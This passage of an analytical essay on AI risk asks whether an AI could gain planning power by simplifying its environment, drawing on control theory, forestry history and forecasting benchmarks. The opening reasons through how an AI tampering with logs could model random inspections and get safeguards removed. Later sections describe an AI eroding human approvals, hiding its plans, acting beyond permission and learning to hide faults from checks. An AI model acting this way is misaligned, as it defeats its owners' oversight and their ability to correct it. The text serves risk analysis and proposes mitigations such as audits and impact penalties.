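Random inspections make the outcome uncertain for an AI, but not hard to model. Suppose a company keeps twenty activity logs and an inspector draws lots each morning to choose one to check. This is easy for the inspector, and an AI that tampers with one log for ten days has a 1 − 0.95^10 = 40% chance of being caught, however clever it is. But the AI could easily calculate that chance, and if it was about to be replaced anyway, it might accept the risk and not interfere with the lottery. Inspections would then be useful as ordinary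 security, but they would not force the AI to reveal itself in advance.

A complication could expose an AI that removes it only if the AI needed it gone and its removal would stand out. The first condition is doubtful because an AI that can respond to events as they happen doesn't need to predict the whole human response. The second is hard to meet in a busy organization. If employees switch off an awkward safeguard fifty times a year for innocent reasons, a fifty-first time won't alarm anyone, and people may welcome an AI's proposal to remove it. The best candidates are therefore things that no employee or program has a legitimate reason to touch, such as a sealed backup channel for reporting problems. But such a channel adds little complexity, and it would work mainly as an ordinary tripwire.

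## What limits how far the world can be simplified?

Some limits on simplification apply even when no opponent is trying to make the world complicated again. The most general one comes from comparing how many different things can go wrong with how many different responses a planner has.

### Matching responses to disturbances

Suppose carts arrive at a warehouse pointing in any of eight compass directions, all equally likely, and a robot has to point each one north. Its turntable can rotate a cart by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The robot can turn a cart north if it arrives pointing north, east, south or west, but not if it arrives pointing diagonally, because none of these rotations takes a diagonal direction to north. At best, the robot can point all the diagonal carts in the same diagonal direction, which leaves two possible final directions.

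A choice among n equally likely possibilities amounts to log_2 n bits. The carts' directions therefore carry 3 bits, the robot's four rotations supply 2, and the outcome keeps the difference:

3 − 2 = 1 bit.

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), proved in the 1950s that no controller can do better if each response leads to different outcomes for different disturbances. Each response can then correct at most one disturbance, so four responses can correct at most four of the eight. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

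A smarter robot would have the same problem. It needs either a turntable with eight positions or carts that arrive in only four directions. The manager could install a guide rail that turns every diagonal cart to the next right angle. The directions would then carry only 2 bits, and the robot's four rotations would be enough.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version of the law with a term for this kind of help:

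V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

Here V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the variety of the disturbances, responses and outcomes in bits, and K is the variety that something passive, such as the rail, absorbs without any response from the controller. Principia Cybernetica Web points out that a controller can have less variety than its environment. People often conclude that it can't because they leave out K. For example, a bacterium can only make its random movements faster or slower, yet it finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment.

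The law also matters less when a controller can accept several outcomes. If the robot can tow a cart that points northeast, the leftover bit does no harm. A planner can therefore cope with a complicated world by responding to some disturbances, blocking others and tolerating the rest.

### Why a wall doesn't need to look

Ashby's calculation assumes that the robot can see which way each cart is pointing. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much such knowledge can help. They measure uncertainty about a system's state X by its entropy,

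H(X) = −Σ p(x) log_2 p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of state x. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits, and a state known for certain has an entropy of zero.

An open-loop controller does the same thing whatever state the system is in. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare it to a hand brake. A closed-loop controller acts on what it has measured. The information it has, I(X;C), is the number of bits by which knowing the controller's state C reduces uncertainty about X. The bound is

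ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_closed is the entropy that the closed-loop controller removes and ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller could remove. Each bit of information therefore removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a robot that wants it off can either flip it or leave it alone. If the robot can't see the switch, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the switch off whichever it does. A perfect sensor supplies one bit of information, so the robot can always get the switch off. A sensor that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits, so the robot can get the switch off 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. More planning won't improve on this unless the robot gets more information.

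A wall needs no information because it sends many starting states to the same end state. Suppose people can cross a square by eight equally popular routes. A wall with one gate sends everybody through the same place, which removes 3 bits of uncertainty per person without anyone having to observe the crowd. To get the same result, a steward who can only tell people to move over by some number of routes must know where each person started, which takes 3 bits per person, or 3,000 bits for a crowd of 1,000.

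The bound suggests that an AI with poor information would do better with blunt changes than with delicate ones. It can block a road, delete a setting or lock a door without knowing who was using them. These changes work by turning several possible situations into one, which also makes them hard to undo. Once eight situations have become one, nobody can tell which of the eight to restore unless somebody kept a record.

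Labels help in a different way, by giving a robot more information from each observation. Barcodes on a warehouse floor do this without making the floor more orderly.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes clear that the inequality covers a single action. A controller that keeps measuring and acting can therefore keep removing uncertainty. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a crowd that always ends up in the wrong street is perfectly predictable. Touchette and Lloyd claim that a controller must be able to limit entropy, but not that this is enough. Engineers can still use the idea on difficult systems. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies it to reducing drag in turbulent flow along a wall.

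### Controlling what nobody can predict

In a chaotic system, small differences between starting states grow exponentially. If they double at every step, predicting 100 steps ahead requires measuring the present 2^100 times as precisely as the forecast needs to be. This difficulty underlies Lawrence's objection that the future soon becomes too misty to compute.

The weather may be worse than that. With ordinary exponential growth, a better measurement always makes the forecast useful for a little longer. But Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that the equations of fluid flow seem to impose a fixed time limit, however small the initial uncertainty. This can happen if errors spread faster at smaller scales. Suppose that an error takes five days to spread from weather systems of one size to those twice as large, but only half as long at each smaller size.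 Even an error that starts in the tiniest eddy then reaches the largest systems within

5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days.

Falko Judt, a meteorologist quoted by GeoGarage (2020), puts the real limit for predicting day-to-day weather at two to three weeks. Broad patterns, such as a long heat wave over a whole region, can sometimes be predicted further ahead.

A controller doesn't have to predict that far ahead, because it can measure and correct the system at every step. If uncertainty doubles at each step, Touchette and Lloyd's bound implies that the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. Over 100 steps, that minimum adds up to 100 bits, as many as the forecast needs. But the controller can collect them through 100 rough measurements, while the forecaster needs them all at the start, from one impossibly precise measurement.

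Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* that the corrections can be very small. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating patterns that it would follow forever if nothing disturbed it. These patterns are unstable, so the system soon leaves any pattern it comes near, but it keeps coming back. The controller chooses a pattern, waits until the system is close to it, and then makes small adjustments to keep the system there.

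The logistic map, a simple chaotic system, shows how this works:

x_(n+1) = r x_n (1 − x_n).

When r is 3.9, x jumps erratically between 0 and 1. If it landed exactly on a certain point near 0.7436, it would stay there, but errors near that point grow by a factor of about 1.9 per step. If x is 0.01 too high, it will be about 0.019 too low at the next step. If the controller raises r to 4.0 for that one step, x will be less than 0.001 too low.

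A controller that can change r by at most 0.1 can only correct errors up to about 0.01, so it has to wait until x falls within a window 0.02 wide. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) describes such a delay for this same equation. If x were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the wait would average 50 steps. If six independent variables had to be in such windows at the same time, the wait would average 50^6 steps, or about 16 billion.

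*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists laboratory systems in which the method has worked, including a vibrating magnetic ribbon, an electrical circuit, a laser and a chemical reaction. The experimenters did not need to know the equations beforehand, because they could estimate what they needed from past measurements. But they needed something to adjust, and they had to measure and respond before the system moved on. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, partly solved the speed problem by calculating each nudge one or more cycles early. Noise can also occasionally throw a controlled system far off its pattern, according to *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos*.

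Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tried a related approach in 2022 on a toy model of the weather with only three variables. The model switches unpredictably between two regimes, a little like two types of weather. Every eight steps, Miyoshi and Sun checked three forecasts, and if any of them showed a switch, they nudged the model to prevent it. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) reports that this kept the model in one regime at least 80% of the time, but that we are far from being able to deflect hurricanes.

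The real atmosphere has far more than three variables, and nobody has a control that adjusts it. Politics looks even less suitable, because a country rarely returns to nearly the same situation, the effects of a nudge may take months to appear, and people who notice the nudge may resist it. People mostly deal with the weather by building houses, which keep out rain without anyone having to predict or steer it.

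### What von Neumann may have said

Gwern's argument that an AI could control what it can't predict draws on a saying attributed to von Neumann: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, a physics paper, quotes it as von Neumann's own words from around 1950. But Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces it to *Infinite in All Directions*, where the physicist Freeman Dyson paraphrased from memory a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton. Gwern acknowledges in a footnote that von Neumann may not have used these words.

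ThatsMaths notes that von Neumann listed weather modification among the possible results of his early work on computer forecasting. Dyson recalled a plan for airplanes to release smoke over unstable parts of the atmosphere, where slight warming or cooling would steer the weather. He thought it would fail because a small push usually moves a chaotic system into another motion that is just as unpredictable. Ott and colleagues' method avoids this problem by measuring the system again before every push, which is much harder to do with a hurricane than with a ribbon in a laboratory.

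The saying also leaves out problems that are hard without being unstable. In an online discussion of Gwern's essay, a complexity theorist who posts as lazygraduatestudent gave the example of working out who would win from a random Go position if both sides played perfectly. No AI may ever be able to do this, and there is nothing in the position to stabilize. Gwern replied that Go boards, unlike the weather, don't come up naturally. That is fair, but some problems in ordinary life, such as finding the best possible schedule for a large airline, are also hard for reasons other than chaos.

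### The forest that was easy to count

A planner may also simplify away something its plan depended on. The best-known example is in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott. Late in the eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber their forests would yield. Mixed woods of all ages were hard to measure, so foresters gradually replaced many of them with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, planted at the same time. They could then estimate the yield from a table.

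Scott calls this making the forest legible, meaning easy for an administrator to read and manage from a distance. His other examples are permanent surnames, standard measures and street grids. In terms of Touchette and Lloyd's bound, legibility increases the information in each observation, as barcodes do for a robot.

According to Scott, the first generation of spruce grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. Later generations did worse, with losses of 20 to 30% in some places. Foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that fed the soil and sheltered birds and insects, and they later tried to replace some of what was lost with nest boxes and imported ant colonies. Because a generation of spruce takes about 80 years to mature, even an experiment lasting decades might have ended before the trouble appeared.

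Historians of German forestry have objected that Scott's account is too simple. Grazing animals and people collecting firewood and leaf litter had already stripped many of the old woods, and foresters often planted spruce because it would grow on poor soil. Not all foresters favored a single species, and by the 1880s the Munich professor Karl Gayer was arguing for mixed forests. Long-term measurements also cast doubt on the idea of a steady decline. Pretzsch and colleagues (2014) found that spruce stands in central Europe were growing faster than they had in 1960, probably because of warmer temperatures and longer growing seasons.

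The spruce forests were therefore more productive than Scott's account suggests, but they were vulnerable. Relying on one species made ordinary years easier to plan for but increased the damage in bad ones. From 2018 onward, drought and bark beetles killed trees across several hundred thousand hectares of Germany, and spruce suffered most. A forest with several species would probably have lost less, since a beetle that attacks spruce usually leaves oak alone.

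Scott did not think all simplification ends badly. He argued that the worst disasters also involved planners with great confidence in their schemes, an authoritarian state that could impose them, and a population too weak to resist. When people cannot resist, planners lose a source of information, because those who object often know what the plan has overlooked.

The parcel robot could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. If it removes the chairs from the corridor, visitors who used to sit along the wall may stand in front of the elevator instead. The robot's map of the corridor would be simpler, but it would predict where people will be less accurately.

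For an AI, destroying a lot at once would be especially risky. Sotala points out that a wrecked world is less studied than the present one, and an AI learns mostly from records of the present one. Sotala also argues that any truly complex task takes a lot of trial and error, as even Go does. An AI that caused the electricity grid to collapse would have fewer people to predict, but it would have to learn by experiment how the survivors, the remaining power stations and its own computers behaved, and it might not survive many experiments.

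### What the changes cost

The laws of physics set a very low minimum on the energy needed to create order. Touchette and Lloyd note that if a fixed action reduces a system's entropy, the entropy of the controller and its surroundings must rise by at least as much. At room temperature, this means giving off about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat for each bit of entropy removed. Lifting a chair onto a cart takes perhaps 50 joules, more than 10^22 times as much. The practical limits on simplifying are the work of moving heavy things and the time and upkeep that the new arrangement needs.

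Some changes also don't last. The earlier formula for upkeep, n(s − m) > C, compares the net saving over n uses with the cost of making the change. If there is a probability p after each use that somebody undoes the change, it lasts for an average of 1/p uses, so it pays off on average only if

(s − m)/p > C.

The kitchen robot spent 1,800 seconds organizing its cupboards to save a net 60 seconds per meal. This saves time on average if the chance that somebody undoes the work is below 60/1,800 per meal, or about 3.3%.

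Visibility makes the condition much stricter for an agent that lacks permission. Let L be the loss it suffers when somebody discovers and reverses the change. The condition becomes

(s − m)/p > C + L.

If the owner responds by switching the robot off for ten hours, L is 36,000 seconds and p has to be below about 0.16%, or one meal in 630. A robot that asks first can organize the kitchen openly and ignore L.

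Irreversible changes also carry a risk because the planner may be wrong. Storing the corridor's chairs might cost $10, while scrapping them costs $2. If there is a 20% chance that the office will need them again, and new ones cost $100, scrapping has an expected cost of $22. Storage is the better choice even though the office will probably never need the chairs again. Blunt changes that the planner made without looking are more likely to be mistakes and are harder to reverse.

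### Do these limits bind an AI harder than people?

Simplifying the environment is most likely to be worthwhile when the same task comes up many times, the change lasts, and the planner either knows what it is removing or can put it back. Factories and warehouses meet these conditions well, but whole societies usually don't, no matter who does the planning.

Ashby's law constrains an AI less in software, where it may have thousands of possible commands and can run many copies of itself at once. Outside software, its responses are limited to what its robots, or the people who follow its instructions, can do, so an AI with one robot arm can respond in fewer ways than a building's caretaker.

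An AI also has better information than people in some places and worse information in others. A program can read every log in a data center, which no employee has time to do. But the employees may know why an odd-looking server has to stay on, even if nobody wrote it down. An AI could ask them, although one hiding its plans would have to be careful about what it asked.

Chaos limits both people and AIs, because the rate at which errors grow depends on the system, not the observer. An AI's faster reactions would help it control a laser or a circuit but would add little to a weather forecast. As lazygraduatestudent points out, an AI that can't solve a hard problem may still beat people, who can't solve it either. Gwern adds in the same discussion that if nobody could control a chaotic system, people would struggle to use it as protection against an AI.

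Ignorance probably limits an AI more than it limits people, at least at first. People who live in a place notice when something stops working, while an AI may rely on records that its own changes have made out of date. A careful AI could make small changes first and watch the results, but it couldn't speed up slow results, such as the growth of trees.

How hard it is for an AI to simplify its environment depends mostly on whether it has permission. An AI that works for a warehouse's owner can have walls moved for what it would cost the owner. One that acts against the owner's wishes has to avoid notice, which rules out most large physical changes. Software is a more promising place for it to start, because changes there take little time or effort. Many can also be reversed from a saved copy, though the owner can use the same copy to undo what the AI has done.

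## Which capabilities could this unlock at about human level, and how dangerous would they be?

An AI that makes mistakes as often as a person can still complete long plans more often than the person, if it shortens them or makes each step harder to get wrong. Suppose each step works with probability p, failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the plan. A plan of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n.

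| Steps | Reliability per step | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 50 | 99% | 61% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% |

The planner in the last row doesn't have to be smarter than the one in the first. A robot hits fewer chairs once the corridor is cleared, even if it steers no better. But simplifying the environment also adds steps to the plan. If clearing the way adds ten steps to the plan of 50, the chance of success drops to 55%, and if it adds 50 steps, the robot gains nothing until it makes the trip again. Very long plans usually fail even when simplified, since halving a plan of 500 steps raises its chance of success from 0.7% to only 8%.

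Real failures often share a cause. If the robot's 1% failure rate comes entirely from days when the elevator is broken, and every step fails on those days, the plan works 99% of the time whatever its length, so shortening it doesn't make it more reliable.

Recovering from errors matters at least as much as avoiding them. If a planner catches and repairs nine out of ten failures, a step that would succeed 99% of the time succeeds 99.9% of the time. A planner that controls its surroundings can often make such repairs possible, for example by saving a copy of a file before changing it. Recovery is harder for an AI acting against its owner's wishes, because one mistake that somebody notices may end the plan.

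The capabilities below run roughly from those where an AI controls most of its surroundings to those where it controls least.

### Software and computer networks

In software, an AI can use every kind of shortcut with little effort. It can write a tool for a job it does often, test a change on a copy, and reorganize the code it works in, as Codex did at OpenAI. With an administrator's account, it can also make a thousand computers identical, so a plan that works on one works on all of them.

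This makes software the most worrying place for an AI with bad aims to have a planning advantage. Few people closely watch changes to software, and much of the economy depends on them. An AI may also act without permission, as Claude showed when it used a flaw on somebody else's server. The owner keeps important advantages, such as backups, logs and the power to revoke access, unless the AI administers those too.

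### Research

AI research partly involves deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming by having each model plan experiments for the same coding agent, which ran them and reported the results. The eight tasks included choosing training data for a language model, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each task set the standard.

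The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt. It needed roughly 17 hours of computing to get where the expert got in 40, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. With only eight tasks, the uncertainty is large, but even the low end of the 95% interval (1.15 to 4.37) puts the model slightly ahead.

The shortcut here is a better method, since one well-chosen experiment makes several others unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn had already simplified the environment by choosing tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, and nobody else touched the data while a model was working. They also did not limit how much the models could think within the 120 hours, so the result shows that the AI uses experiments better but does not show that it needs less thought.

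Choosing which problems to work on may be harder for AI. Anthropic tests this with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original test, scored 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

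Better research judgment could be dangerous because it could speed up AI development. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on TasteVal has doubled about every three months. Jaffe and Sherburn put that trend into an existing forecasting model, and its probability that better judgment alone would set off self-sustaining AI progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive. Their other measure, the quality of the models' final results, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

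### Logistics and manufacturing

Changing the environment has worked best in factories and warehouses, but an AI that arrives late may gain less there. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critique of the argument that AI threatens human survival, calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom". Forks have little headroom because existing ones already do nearly everything a fork can. Route planning also has little if programs can already find routes at most 0.05% longer than the shortest one.

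An AI would therefore have to change the problem, perhaps by moving a warehouse or redesigning a product so that robots can assemble it. That requires money, builders and the owner's consent. AlphaEvolve's 0.7% saving in Google's data centers probably shows roughly how much clever planning adds in a well-run business, so the danger is also modest, at least until an AI controls factories that can make what it needs.

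### Forecasting

Forecasters usually can't change what they are predicting, so they rely on better models and methods. On ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, answering 50-50 on every question earns 50 points, and being certain and right every time earns 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) scores 68.9, the best specialized AI 68.8, and an ordinary person 62.8.

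The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the models, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. The forecasting company Good Judgment makes this its main objection in *Not So Fast*.

A more recent contest avoids the problem by giving both sides the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system individually.

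These results fit a prediction that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They doubted that AI would forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, because much of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves. AI has matched expert forecasters very quickly but hasn't clearly surpassed them. Matching them at a small fraction of the cost is already useful to a planner with thousands of questions.

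Planners need a different kind of forecast, about what would happen if they took some action. The experts consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these conditional questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on simulated worlds, which researchers can replay a thousand times to find the true probabilities. In the strategy game Freeciv, the models usually adjusted their forecasts in the right direction after learning a fact about the future, but by the wrong amount. None did better than a forecast that ignored the fact and simply used the average from other games. Most models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so they could probably do better.

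Another of the simulations comes close to testing whether a simplified world is easier to predict. The models forecast how an epidemic would spread after a vaccination campaign:

| Share of people vaccinated | Average error score | Correlation between a model's general ability and its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Errors fell as the intervention grew stronger, although a small outbreak also leaves less room for large errors. The last column is evidence against the idea that simplification would give an AI a lead, because the forecaster's capability seemed to matter less the more the campaign suppressed the epidemic. The trend is uncertain with so few models, but it makes sense that an easier problem lets weaker planners catch up.

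### Persuasion and political strategy

An AI has the least control over a plan that depends on what people decide. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4, when it had some personal information about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the online debates that had a clear winner. But people lost nothing by changing their answers after a short debate, as they would by handing over money or power.

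An AI could try to make people easier to predict, or focus on the few whose decisions matter most. If it found an approach that works, it could also repeat it in millions of conversations, which no human persuader can do. But people would learn from these attempts too. Grace describes a possible future in which advertisements improve but people soon get better at resisting them, although she guesses that AI has a lot of room to improve on human performance. A political trick that surprises everybody in one election may fail in the next. The danger is greatest where an AI needs to succeed only once, such as in persuading an official to give an AI permanent authority over something.

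### Does the advantage shrink with time?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman predict that AI will be strongest at tasks whose results people can check soon afterwards. They imagine two companies, one run by an AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They doubt that the first would have much advantage, because extra intelligence helps less as plans reach further into an unpredictable future, until a simple rule of thumb does as well as a sophisticated model.

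One argument that long-range strategy does not reward raw intelligence rests on Swedish army tests, in which the future heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors scored 1.2. If strategy did reward intelligence, the argument goes, companies would choose cleverer leaders. A second argument is that long plans would be hard to learn. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a beginner gets through 10 actions 60% of the time but through 100 only 0.6% of the time, and so has almost no successes to learn from.

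Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that short, well-defined tasks favor AI, but thought the evidence about executives was very weak. Companies also choose leaders for experience and other skills, which lowers their average test score even if intelligence helps a great deal. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, objected to the argument from chaos. The state of a chaotic system that stays within fixed bounds eventually stops reflecting where it started, but wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries. A planner can aim at such slow trends without predicting each day's events. Barak answered that simple methods capture those trends nearly as well as complicated ones.

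Experiments partly support Barak. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made better short-range forecasts in Freeciv but worse long-range ones, apparently because they noticed fast growth and were too confident it would continue. Lee and colleagues, including Merrill and Karger, later found that more capable models did better at every range in the same game, but the best model's error was still almost six times that of a rule that added the average change from other games. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because the models had not seen those games, but it shows how well a simple rule can do.

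Simplification could weaken the argument, because it can turn a long problem into several short ones. Suppose a company's ten-year plan works only if the price of steel stays within a certain range, and that this has a 90% chance each year. The plan then has a 35% chance of working for all ten years. If the company signs a ten-year contract at a fixed price, with a supplier who has a 97% chance of honoring it, the plan's chance rises to 97%. The company has replaced a hard forecast of steel prices with a negotiation that takes less than a month, which is the sort of task where Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel.

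A program that learns to estimate progress can also shorten a problem. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) reports that in pairs of positions from eight strategy games, the side with the higher score on the board went on to do worse between 8% and 68% of the time. It therefore trains a program to estimate how a position will turn out and rewards Freeciv agents for reaching promising positions. The agents did best when training started with the game's own rewards and shifted to these estimates later. But the training depends on replaying saved games, which isn't possible with a real company's history.

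Long horizons therefore protect people less than Barak and Edelman suggest, at least where an AI can keep the things its plan depends on from changing. Their comparison between the two companies holds up better, because a human executive can also sign the steel contract, with an AI adviser to negotiate it. Someone also has to make the long-range judgment of whether the company will still want steel in ten years.

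### When human choice is the uncertainty

People are often the least predictable part of a plan. If an AI's project needs 20 approvals and each has a 95% chance of being granted, the project has a 36% chance of getting through. The AI could raise that chance by making better proposals, but removing the approvals would raise it to 100%. The people in charge require approvals so that they can say no.

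An AI whose aims differed from ours could cause a catastrophe by gradually removing people's ability to affect the outcome. It might begin with changes its owners welcome, such as replacing a slow committee with an automatic rule. Later it could make itself hard to replace, influence the people who still had a say, or use force against those it could not influence. Harford quotes the writer Carissa Véliz, who holds that you can be certain where a person will be tomorrow only if you make them go there.

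An AI that wants a predictable world has a reason to interfere with anyone whose choices affect its plan, even if they own nothing it needs and pose no threat. This differs somewhat from the more familiar dangers, where an AI competes with people for resources they own or resists shutdown and is mainly concerned with those who can switch it off. But the desire for predictability is also easier to satisfy, because the AI gains nothing more by controlling someone once it can predict them well enough or can arrange its plan so that their choices don't matter.

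The dangers overlap too much for their probabilities to be added together. Whether humans shut an AI down is one of the uncertainties it could remove by simplifying its environment, and gaining control of resources is one way to make them predictable. Simplification mostly gives an AI another way to reach the same outcome, and a motive to start with small changes that look harmless.

Grace gives several reasons to doubt that an AI would take over the world. Doing so would take enormous effort and resources, and it is far from the best way to achieve most goals. She would like some good romance, for example, but doesn't see world domination as the way to get it. Many AIs may also behave like a competent employee, without pursuing any goal to an extreme. And intelligence is only one source of power. An AI may lack money, legal rights, allies and trust, while its opponents have AI tools of their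 own.

The point about cost is persuasive against a sudden takeover by an AI of roughly human ability, but less so against the gradual route, because removing one approval may cost almost nothing and pay for itself within days. Grace also points out that the usual argument for catastrophe would apply to corporations, whose goals also differ from ours, yet they have not destroyed the world. Corporations do simplify their surroundings, by using standard contracts and lobbying for stable rules. But they are made of people, who can refuse to take part, go on strike or talk to the police. That protection would be much weaker in an organization that had handed most of its work to AI.

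Grace still thinks catastrophe is a reasonable concern, but not overwhelmingly likely. Christiano, who disagreed with much of Barak and Edelman's essay, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 10–20%. Neither was assessing the risk from simplification in particular.

### Lowering the risk

One remedy is to penalize an AI for its side effects. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an agent should lose reward when an action changes its ability to achieve a set of other goals. In simplified form, it maximizes

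R − λ × (average change in ability),

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose clearing the corridor earns the parcel robot 2 points. It also lowers the robot's ability to seat a visitor from 10 to 0 and leaves its ability to water the plants unchanged. The average change is 5, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 2.5 points, and the robot leaves the chairs alone.

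A badly designed penalty could encourage the control over people that it should prevent. If the robot lost points whenever the corridor differed from how it looked that morning, it would have a reason to stop visitors from moving the chairs. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind dealt with this by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. That outcome is easy to calculate in a small simulation but much harder in an office.

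Limiting an AI's authority doesn't require such calculations. Its owners can keep approvals, logs and backups under accounts it can't change, and let its permissions expire unless a person renews them. They can also give it short assignments. For example, if clearing a corridor takes five minutes and saves two minutes per delivery, a robot planning only for its next two deliveries has no reason to clear it.

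Barak and Edelman likewise favor powerful systems with short-term goals, which people could use to secure their computers and monitor other AIs. Christiano mainly disagreed about whether those goals would stay short-term. Suppose a company trains an AI on how well its code seems to work, and the AI learns to hide faults. If the company discovers this months later and trains the AI not to do it, the AI may become honest, or it may learn to hide faults from later checks as well. In the second case, the company has trained it to pursue long-term goals. AIs with such goals would also be poor monitors of one another.

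The owners would also benefit from measuring how much an AI changes its environment, since ordinary tests of success don't measure this. They could count the settings it changes outside its task, the approvals that disappear, and the changes a person could reverse within a day. Jaffe and Sherburn already use an AI auditor to look for cheating in the records of each TasteVal run, and people confirm whatever it flags. A similar auditor could look for unnecessary changes to the environment. It would work best if it compared short and long assignments, since an AI that changes more when it expects to stay longer is probably trying to make its later work easier.
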